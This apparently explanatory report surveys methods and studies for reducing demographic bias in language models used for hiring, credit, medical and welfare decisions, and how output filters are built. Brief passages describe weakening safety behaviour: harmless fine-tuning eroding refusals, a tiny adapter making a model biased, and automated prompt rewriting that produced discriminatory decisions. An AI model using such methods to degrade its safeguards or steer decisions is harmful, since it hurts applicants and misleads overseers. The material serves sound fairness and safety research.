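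Most of the effort goes into building the pairs of answers. *BiasFilter* (2025) generated 30,000 completions of 6,000 prompts with five language models and had GPT-4 score each for stereotypes. It then paired the most and least biased completions, dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 15 points, and had people check the rest, which left about 4,200 pairs. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) starts instead from patient questions that differ only in demographic details and ranks the answers against a stronger model's reference answer. In both cases, what counts as unbiased depends largely on another model's judgement.

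Preference training uses fixed pairs of favourable and unfavourable answers, so the model never gets feedback on its own new answers. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) assembles such pairs for 20,999 prompts and compares preference training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does provide that feedback. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, four in the paper's experiments, and a reward model trained to score bias rates them. The update favours answers rated above the group's average, so the model can still learn from the least biased answer when all four are biased.

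Both methods evaluate each answer alone, although the bias may lie in the difference between two acceptable answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore trained on both versions of a prompt together. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it should not, their objective penalises a gap between the average rewards for the two sets of answers. But the reward model was also biased, scoring identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. In their final version, they rewrote the answers to refer to the same person and scored both sets under the same prompt, so that the prompt's effect on the scores cancels out. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*,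 address bias in the reward model itself by training it under a constraint such as equalised odds, and prove that its fairness carries over to the fine-tuned model.

### A fairness penalty in the loss

Developers can also write the fairness metric into the objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × gap between groups

The task loss measures ordinary errors, and the weight λ (lambda) determines how much accuracy training gives up to narrow the gap between groups. Suppose recruiters scored identical CVs 72 under names common in group A and 64 under names common in group B. If the developers use squared error as the task loss and add a penalty of λ times the squared gap, the total loss is lowest when the gap equals 8 ÷ (1 + 2λ). The gap is eight points at λ = 0, four at λ = 0.5 and 1.6 at λ = 2, and both scores move towards 68 as it narrows. In a real model, a very large λ can outweigh the task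 loss, and a model that gave every candidate 68 would have no gap but would be useless for choosing between them.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a sensible way to choose λ, which is to retrain the model at each of several values and keep the smallest value that meets the fairness constraint. The drawback is that each value requires another training run. For a provider, the constraint would be the tolerance in its bias profile.

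The gap also has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, because training needs a gradient to follow. Accuracy changes in jumps, since each answer is either right or wrong. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) replaces accuracy with a smooth version and penalises the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, at λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. This is harder for small groups, which may be missing from a batch. The paper gives the example of data in which 4.3% of patients are Hispanic. About a quarter of batches of 32 would contain no Hispanic patients, so those updates could not directly improve accuracy for that group.

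A model can be fine-tuned with a penalty for scoring two texts differently when they differ only in the group they mention. This does not require group data about real people. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposed this method, called counterfactual logit pairing, and *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) writes the penalty as λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|, where λ is the penalty's weight, g is the model's raw score, x is the original text and x′ is the text with the group word swapped. The swap must leave the right answer unchanged, and some swaps do not. The 2018 paper notes that a harmless comment about "black power" may well become toxic when it refers to "white power" instead. Swapping a woman's name for a man's in a CV can also leave details that make little sense, such as membership of a women's engineering network.

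### Removing group information from the representation

Inside the model, each text becomes a long list of numbers, its representation. If these numbers reveal the applicant's gender, later layers can use it. The fourth method tries to remove that information:

total loss = task loss + λ × I(z; f)

The mutual information I(z; f) measures how much the representation f reveals about the group z, and is zero if f reveals nothing. Developers usually cannot calculate it directly, so they use adversarial training. They attach a small classifier and train it to predict the group from f, while training the main model to do its task and make the classifier's predictions less accurate.

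*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) describes two methods. In the first, developers train the model to predict the sensitive attribute, make it unlearn that ability, and then train it for the task. In the second, they add a loss term that keeps the task training separate from what predicts the attribute. Developers can give each attribute its own weight if there are several. For a model that reads chest X-rays, *FairLLaVA* (2026) uses weights of 0.2 for race, 0.6 for age and 0.1 for gender, roughly in proportion to the original gaps between groups.

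The developers need a group label for every training example, and labels for ethnic origin or health are specially protected data. If the classifier is too weak to find the group in the representation, its failure is little evidence that the information is gone, so the developers should test the finished model with a new, stronger classifier.

### Adapters

Updating every parameter of a large language model is expensive, whichever objective the developers choose. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, now a common form of adapter. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

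W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file that stores the changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

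After training, developers can add the adapter's update BA to the original weights W₀, and the model then runs as fast as the original. They can also subtract BA, which lets a provider checking for bias run the same CVs through the original model. A small adapter can still change the model's behaviour a lot, because it acts on every input.

### Two ways of removing gender from a recruitment model

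Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tested two ways of keeping gender out of a CV scorer. They used 24,000 synthetic profiles from ten occupations, each with a short biography and seven features, such as education and experience, that did not include gender. Each profile had an unbiased score, from a formula weighted by human resources experts, and a biased version that lowered women's scores relative to men's. The researchers froze two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained a small network to predict the score from the seven features and the model's representation of the biography.

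They then shortlisted the 500 highest-scoring candidates. These are the results with BERT, where the true positive rate is the share of the best candidates, by unbiased score, who reached the shortlist:

| Training | Women on shortlist | Ratio of women to men or men to women, whichever is lower | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 0.95 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
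| Biased scores | 30.6% | 0.44 | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 0.97 | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 0.85 | 86.4% | 79.6% |

With biased scores, the network inferred gender from the biographies and used it to reproduce the bias. The shortlist also got worse overall, as the true positive rate for both genders combined fell from 78.2% to 71.2%.

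For the masking method, the researchers used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. They took the 20 most influential words in each CV, then listed the 30 that appeared most often for each gender in each of four job sectors. The lists included openly gendered words, but also "children", "family" and "husband" for women in some sectors. In education, "psychology" and "health" appeared for women and "technology", "engineering" and "economics" for men. After the researchers masked the listed words, along with names, and retrained the model on the same biased scores, the shortlist had almost equal numbers of women and men.

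For the adversarial method, Peña and colleagues attached a gender classifier to the network's first layer, which outputs 300 numbers, and set λ to 0.1. This left a larger gap than masking but found more of the best candidates, 83.0% overall, which was even more than with training on unbiased scores. They suggest that the network had to rely more on the other features. Masking may also have removed useful information, since "engineering" describes a career as well as suggesting gender. RoBERTa gave similar results, with ratios of 0.49 before treatment, 0.96 after masking and 0.83 after adversarial training.

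When the researchers plotted the representations after adversarial training, profiles grouped by job sector again, but men and women still formed separate clusters within each sector. The training had not removed all the gender information, which is consistent with the remaining gap.

The experiment is unusually clear because the researchers added the bias themselves and knew the correct scores. A provider with real hiring records has no unbiased scores to check against. The researchers also made the men and women in the data equally qualified, whereas in real CVs, experience, job titles and working hours may all differ by gender.

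### How proxies restore what was removed

Neutral details such as a postcode or a career gap can act as proxies for group membership. If past scores were lower for women, a model trained to predict those scores becomes more accurate by using any detail that helps distinguish women from men. If developers remove names, the model uses the next best clue instead.

Several weak clues can together strongly indicate an applicant's gender. Suppose a CV contains three features that are each three times as common among women as among men. If the features are independent and the applicant pool is evenly split, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Deleting any one feature still leaves odds of 9 to 1.

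Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models could infer ethnicity and gender from CVs for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 neutral CVs without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders, which gave 4,000 variants. The models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. The researchers chose stereotypical markers, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so these traits will often be harder to infer from real CVs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also found signs of gender in the wording of German CVs written by every family of language models it examined.

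Counterfactual examples and pair penalties teach the model to ignore the group signal that the developers swapped, but they do not discourage it from using a proxy for the group, such as a postcode. Matched-pair tests also miss proxies, because inserting group signals into CVs by hand breaks their natural links with the other details, as *PopResume* (2026) points out. A penalty on the gap in outcomes between real groups covers proxies because it applies whatever caused the gap. Adversarial training covers them to the extent that the classifier can detect them.

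Some proxies are also relevant to the job. Fluency in Turkish can indicate ethnic origin, but it is a qualification for a post serving Turkish-speaking customers. The provider has to decide which uses of such proxies are legitimate, because this cannot be derived from a training objective.

### Prompts, activation edits and thresholds

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is a prompt that tells the model to disregard race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on leading models of the time. They reduced bias to almost nothing in simple hiring tests. But when the prompts also included a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written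 reasons never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

A prompt can also include worked examples. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that select a few past cases, for instance so that half are from the disadvantaged group and half have a favourable outcome. The prompt has room for only a small part of the training data, and in the paper's experiments fine-tuning on all of it worked substantially better.

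Karvonen and Marks also edited activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. They averaged the activations for texts that signalled each of two groups, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u, scaled to length 1. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

If one group averages 5 along this direction and the other averages 1, the method moves every applicant to the midpoint, 3. The researchers did this at every layer for both race and gender. Bias fell below 2.5 percentage points in all their tests, including those where the only clue to race was a college affiliation. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to open models.

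The third alternative adjusts decisions after the model has produced a score. A provider can set cut-offs by group to equalise error rates, or change only decisions close to the cut-off, where the model is least certain. This generally requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and separate cut-offs risk direct discrimination. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adapts the approach to closed language models. The method takes the model's probability for each answer, then uses labelled examples with known groups to adjust the outputs to the chosen fairness metric. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) samples several chains of reasoning for each case instead of using cut-offs. A separate model scores every step for bias, and answers from the fairer chains get more weight. Each decision therefore requires several model runs.

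A provider's access to the model determines which of these methods it can use. Many vendors keep their models on their own servers and give customers access only through an API, an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs.

| Access | Fine-tuning | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the parameters | All four methods | Prompts, activation edits, thresholds |
| API with a training service | Counterfactual examples, and preference pairs if the service accepts them | Prompts, thresholds |
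| API for outputs only | None | Prompts, thresholds |

If the API returns no probabilities, the provider can ask the model for a score from 1 to 100, though this allows only a coarser threshold. It can also use Peña and colleagues' design by training its own small scorer on text representations, which some vendors sell through an API. The language model stays closed, but the provider controls the scorer's loss and can add a fairness penalty or a gender classifier to it.

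## Whether fine-tuning reduces bias, and what else it changes

Fine-tuning can remove most of the bias that a stereotype benchmark measures while hardly changing the model's decisions about people. A stereotype benchmark is a fixed set of questions that test, for example, whether a model associates debt with women more than with men. In a decision test, evaluators give the model applications and compare the outcomes by group. This is much closer to what the provider of a CV screener or a credit tool has to show.

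### Stereotypes and decisions in the same models

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, measured both. They fine-tuned three small open models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 78% and the other answer 22%. The training objective lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer, raised that of the other, and penalised the squared gap between the two probabilities. Another term kept the model close to the original on neutral questions.

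On questions kept out of training, Llama's gap fell to 6 points. The researchers then trained the original and treated models in the same way on three datasets, to predict whether a person has a job, earns more than $50,000 or is a good credit risk. The last three columns of the table give the gap between men's and women's selection rates before and after the treatment. All figures are in percentage points.

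| Model | Stereotype gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 56 → 6 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 61 → 9 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | 42 → 3 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

Fairness improved in 23 of the 27 comparisons across three metrics, and the improvement was statistically significant for each metric. The treatment carried over to decisions, but on the income data it narrowed a gap of more than 30 points by about one point. This is probably because more men than women in that dataset earn over $50,000, and training for accuracy teaches the model this difference again. The credit results changed the most, but that dataset covers only 1,000 people and each figure averages three random splits of the data, so both Llama's deterioration and Phi's improvement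 are uncertain.

Other objectives did worse on the stereotype questions. Preference training reduced Llama's gap only from 56 points to 51. When trained without the penalty on the gap, Gemma 2 gave the non-stereotypical answer a probability of nearly 100%, so its bias reversed and grew.

The best decision results came from combining the stereotype treatment with counterfactual examples. In another set-up, Arzaghi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a frozen model's text representations. On the employment data, the stereotype treatment alone cut Llama's gap from 8.4 points to 7.1, and counterfactual examples alone cut it to 8.0. Together they cut it to 1.4, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.6%. Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini improved about as much. On the income data, though, the combination only cut Llama's gap from 30.2 points to 28.8.

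### When the result depends on the measure

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose may also change a model's bias. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) examined embedding models, which turn CVs and job adverts into lists of numbers so that a recommender can match CVs with similar adverts. She used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions and measured how similar each model's numbers were for men and women in the same profession, counting lower similarity as more bias.

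The original model scored 0.776. A version fine-tuned to classify pairs of documents as relevant or irrelevant scored 0.764, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.218). A version fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's outputs, scored 0.599 (p < 0.00000001).

That result is weak evidence that distillation itself increases bias. When Yadav re-centred the representations or removed their most dominant directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The score can also fall because a model spreads all biographies further apart, whatever the gender. A second benchmark showed more stereotyping in some categories, but with 24 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance. The result is still a good reason to measure bias again after any fine-tuning.

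Yadav also corrected an error in her own analysis that a provider could easily make. Her first test compared every man's biography with every woman's, which gave up to 290 million pairs in one profession, and treated the pairs as independent. Because the pairs came from a few thousand people, they were not independent, and the test made a trivial difference of 0.0046 appear overwhelmingly statistically significant. She then switched to comparing the models profession by profession.

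### CV screening across model generations

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a matched-pair test on 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and created pairs of fictional candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

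The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from May 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 2.43). An earlier field experiment with employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

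The measured gender bias also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training, the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training, first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but their study design cannot confirm it because the models differ in developer, size and training data, and only one model represents 2023. To isolate the effect of post-training, they would have had to test the same models before and after it.

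A small average gap can also hide many decisions that change with the candidate's name. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 3.0 points in favour of Black names, but the two candidates received different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the candidate with the Black name and 1,460 the one with the White name. A provider that reports only the average would miss most of these cases, so it should also report the share of pairs with different answers.

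### The wording of job adverts

A screener's bias can depend on text the employer writes. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles listed identical qualifications and explicitly stated their gender or race.

Women scored 6.72 on average for adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The difference was highly significant, whereas men's scores rose only from 6.85 to 7.11, which chance could explain. The two kinds of advert also had different job titles, but when the researchers showed only the descriptions, the difference for women was still 0.69 points. However, the significant result is a difference between women's scores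 for the two kinds of advert, and women scored only 0.13 points lower than men for the "competitive" adverts.

For race, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 20 adverts. One used inclusive language, such as a promise of equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that can be code for excluding people.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Exclusionary advert | Drop |
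|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

The wording of the advert had an effect of 0.74 for Black candidates and 0.32 for White candidates, on a scale where 0 means that the two sets of scores overlap completely and 1 means that they do not overlap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates. Non-White candidates' scores did fall the furthest, but from a higher starting point, and White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern under inclusive adverts "prosocial overcorrection".

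The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an explicit label such as "Black or African American" is a stronger cue than a name, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models or ordinary CVs. The experiment still gives providers reason to test their screeners on several styles of advert. Providers should also check for gaps in both directions, because the ban on direct discrimination protects men and majority groups too.

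### Prompts and activation edits in realistic hiring tests

In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, how well instructions against bias worked depended on the model and the rest of the prompt. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names. In the simple test, the four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 points at most. When the prompt also described the employer, using text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even with the same instructions against bias.

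Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta text when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasons before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted Meta's language on diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

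In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, asking models for reasons when they scored CVs for a shortlist slightly increased the average disparity between groups, from 0.063 to 0.072. Because two studies had opposite results, a provider can't assume that written reasons make decisions fairer.

Editing the activations was more reliable than prompting. Karvonen and Marks calculated the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial texts and applied the edit to the real CVs. The remaining gap was below one point in most tests. The average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in tests where the models had shown little bias before the edit.

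A cruder version of the edit, which set the race and gender signal to zero instead of moving it to the midpoint, left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which erased race information from two smaller models, only halved the bias and carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

The tests covered two racial groups and two genders, and typically included no detailed job description. The results support using activation edits rather than prompts for an open model, but they do not show whether edits work better than fine-tuning, because the researchers did not fine-tune any model.

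### Associations that survive training

A model can pass direct tests for bias and still make stereotyped associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to follow human values, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On a standard benchmark of questions that lack the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied to 98% of the questions that it could not tell.

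The researchers then adapted a method from psychology. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to pair each with one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across 33,600 responses, the models showed a significant tendency to follow 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

In a second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then had to decide which of two roles each should get. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. The decisions again followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the models refused to answer in about a fifth of cases.

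With samples this large, even slight tendencies are statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. Bai and colleagues' test statistics imply an average bias of about 0.42 standard deviations for word associations and 0.22 for decisions. The second figure is modest, and the decision test encourages a contrast because the model has to give the two people different roles. Most CV screeners score one applicant at a time, though a tool that decides which of several vacancies suits each candidate is closer to the test. Bai and colleagues ran it in early 2024, so it covers none of the models released since.

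Later work suggests that the training itself can contribute to bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment training increased implicit bias in models' outputs, which they link to models becoming less aware of race. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) applied the word-pairing method to medical stereotypes and reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 responses, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.45, about twice the score of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

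Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such associations inside a model that made even-handed decisions. They gave the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with each pair differing only in a racially associated name. Approval rates and the model's confidence were the same for both groups. However, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups' applications grew from layer to layer until just before the last layer.

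To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers calculated its average, multiplied it by up to 40 and added it back at various layers. At sensitive layers, pushing applications in one direction reversed nearly all the decisions, while pushing them in the other reversed far fewer. In Qwen 2.5, another open model, the asymmetry was the other way round.

The experiment shows that the model holds information about race in a form that can change its decisions, but not that this happens in normal use, where the signal would never be 40 times its usual strength. The practical concern is later changes to the model. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma consistently biased by training an adapter with fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, about one for every two million parameters in the model. They also had a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the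 decisions disadvantaged applicants with Black names, though no version of the prompt contained an instruction to do so.

### A medical test of retrieval

*First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) tests a medical retrieval workflow, which is neither fine-tuning nor an output filter. The workflow searches the web and a database of medical cases, and a language model uses the results to list possible diagnoses. Xing and Gouliev took ten real emergency cases, changed only the patient's stated race, and ran each version ten times. They recorded how high the model ranked the three diagnoses that experts considered most important.

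With DeepSeek V3, the average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 places to 0.16. The reduction is small, and there was little bias to reduce, because the model had shown no statistically significant racial difference in any of the ten cases even without retrieval. The paper also counts higher average p-values as an improvement, but a p-value does not measure the size of a bias.

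Another problem is that the workflow gave a weight of 90% to a database of real cases and experts' lists of diagnoses. If the database included the test cases, the model could largely copy the experts' answers, which would be the same for every race. A hospital's new patients would not be in the database, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the workflow would treat them.

### Harm to other groups and loss of accuracy

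Reducing one bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four techniques to ten models, each time targeting one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession) and measuring all four.

Their main score combines bias with coherence:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

Here S is the percentage of test items on which the model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. Coherence is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a technique lowers S to 55 but also lowers coherence to 75, the score falls to 67.5, even though the model has become less biased.

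The score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for other stereotypes worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. Techniques aimed at racial bias, for example, lowered the score for stereotypes about professions by an average of 3.2 points.

BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's parameters, reduced the targeted stereotype most often, in 72.5% of its runs. But its training examples came from the same benchmark used to test it, which probably inflated that figure. A prompt against stereotypes reduced the targeted stereotype in 45% of runs. The religion results are the least certain because they come from 78 test items, so one changed answer moves S by 1.3 points.

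Two of the four techniques edit activations, one adds a prompt, and BiasEdit alters a single layer, so none is ordinary fine-tuning. A provider therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often fine-tuning will harm other groups, but they do show that such harm is common enough to test for. A provider that trains a screener to treat women fairly should also check the screener's results by age and ethnic origin.

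Accuracy can also fall. In Arzaghi and colleagues' credit test, training the simple classifier with counterfactual examples cut Llama's selection gap from 7.9 points to 1.2, but accuracy fell from 80% to 71%. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would be almost as accurate and would have no gap. When a gap disappears, the provider should check whether the model still distinguishes between applicants.

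### Safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless data could make them less likely to refuse dangerous requests, despite their developers' safety training. A likely explanation is that ordinary training examples always reward the model for doing what the user asks, and never for refusing.

Tripathy and Buckmann cite this finding as a precedent for their own, and their adapter experiment extends the concern from refusals to fairness. They deliberately trained the model to be biased, so the result shows how little training is needed to make a model biased, but not how often fine-tuning does this by accident. Yadav's models were fine-tuned without that aim, but her measure was too unstable to settle whether bias had increased.

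Each provider has to measure the size of the effect in its current models. A provider that fine-tunes a benefits assistant to write more even-handed assessments should repeat its tests for harmful answers as well as those for bias. The same applies when a deployer adds its own adapter, because the provider tested the model without it.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a bias correction on real welfare applicants. Its Smart Check model, which was not a language model, scored their applications and flagged those that might need investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on historical data with 15 data points per application, and an employee checked the applications it flagged.

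*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter by Mark, a keynote speaker, gives some technical details second-hand. The city used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each data point so officials can see what raised a score. When early tests showed bias against migrants and men, the city reweighted the training data.

Amsterdam seems to have taken the problem seriously. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident it had built a fair system and released everything at once when journalists asked for the code and documents in 2023. By contrast, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

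Amsterdam then ran a pilot on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city concluded that the model was not effective enough and abandoned the system. By Mark's account, the bias had shifted from migrants and men to Dutch nationals and women.

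Reweighting balances the groups in the old files, but new applicants may differ from the people in those files. Suppose few women in the old files had irregular earnings, but many women who apply during a pilot do. A model that treats irregular earnings as a warning sign will flag more women, however well the weights balanced the old files. One cannot tell from the pilot's outcome whether something like this happened in Amsterdam or whether the model had other faults.

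One city's experience shows that a model can pass its developer's tests and still treat groups unequally in use, and that a limited pilot can reveal this before the system is used on everyone. A single case is not enough to establish how often reweighting fails.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The matched-pair experiments support causal claims about names, but only for the model and prompt tested. These claims may not hold for other prompts, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding a paragraph about the employer was enough to create a gap.

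Arzaghi and colleagues compared copies of the same models with and without fine-tuning, so they can attribute the changes to it. In the three small models they tested, fine-tuning greatly reduced gender stereotypes and slightly improved decisions on average. The study does not cover race, age or disability, and it uses standard research datasets rather than records from a working credit or hiring system.

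None of these studies fine-tuned a language model to reduce bias, used it to screen real applicants and compared the outcomes with those of the original model. There is therefore no direct evidence here that fine-tuning makes hiring fairer in practice, or that it cannot. Nor is there enough evidence that post-training caused the reversal between model generations, or that hidden associations regularly lead to unfair decisions. A provider can find out whether fine-tuning makes its own product fairer by running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same realistic applications, with all the groups at risk and several styles of job advert, and then repeating the comparison in a limited pilot.

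## How an output filter is built and its threshold set

A fine-tuned model still produces some harmful outputs, and an output filter has to stop them before they reach anyone. To build one, the provider writes a policy that defines harm for its product, labels examples, chooses a type of filter, sets a threshold and decides what happens to each stopped output.

The policy depends heavily on the use. For example, a school tutor that marks pupils' answers and chooses their next exercise needs a different policy from a triage assistant that asks emergency patients about their symptoms, ranks them by urgency and advises them while they wait. Annex III of the AI Act classifies both uses as high-risk.

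### Writing the policy

Cloud companies sell ready-made filters with general policies. The default categories in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* are violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also lists insults, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. A polite sentence that tells a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of paracetamol fits none of these categories.

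The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which presents a filter for medical AI, lists harms that matter for the triage assistant, such as dosing errors, dangerous drug combinations and missing warnings about urgent conditions. General-purpose guard models, which are trained to spot harmful text, scored only about 50 to 60 out of 100 on the report's medication tasks. A missing warning is especially hard for a general filter to catch because every sentence in the answer may be correct.

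For the tutor, *Generative AI*, the Department for Education's product safety standards for England, last updated in January 2026, covers much more than toxic content. Products should not give a full solution before the pupil has made a genuine attempt, so a correct solution to an equation could pass any toxicity check and still break the standards. Products should also avoid phrases that could isolate a child, such as "No one else will understand", and alert staff when a pupil discloses a possible safeguarding problem.

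A general category can also be too broad. Mistral, a French AI company, offers a health category that covers detailed or tailored medical advice. This category suits a bank's chatbot, which should give no such advice, but on the triage assistant it would flag correct doses as well as wrong ones.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples close to the boundary, including some that the filter should let through. It advises against words such as "usually" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. For the two products, a few invented entries might be:

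| | School tutor | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Gives the full solution before the pupil has tried a step | States a dose above the limit for the patient's age or weight |
| Let through | Points to the line where the pupil's working goes wrong | Explains what a drug is for without giving a dose |
| Send to a person | Replies to a hint that someone at home is hurting the pupil | Gives a weight-based dose when the patient's weight is unknown |

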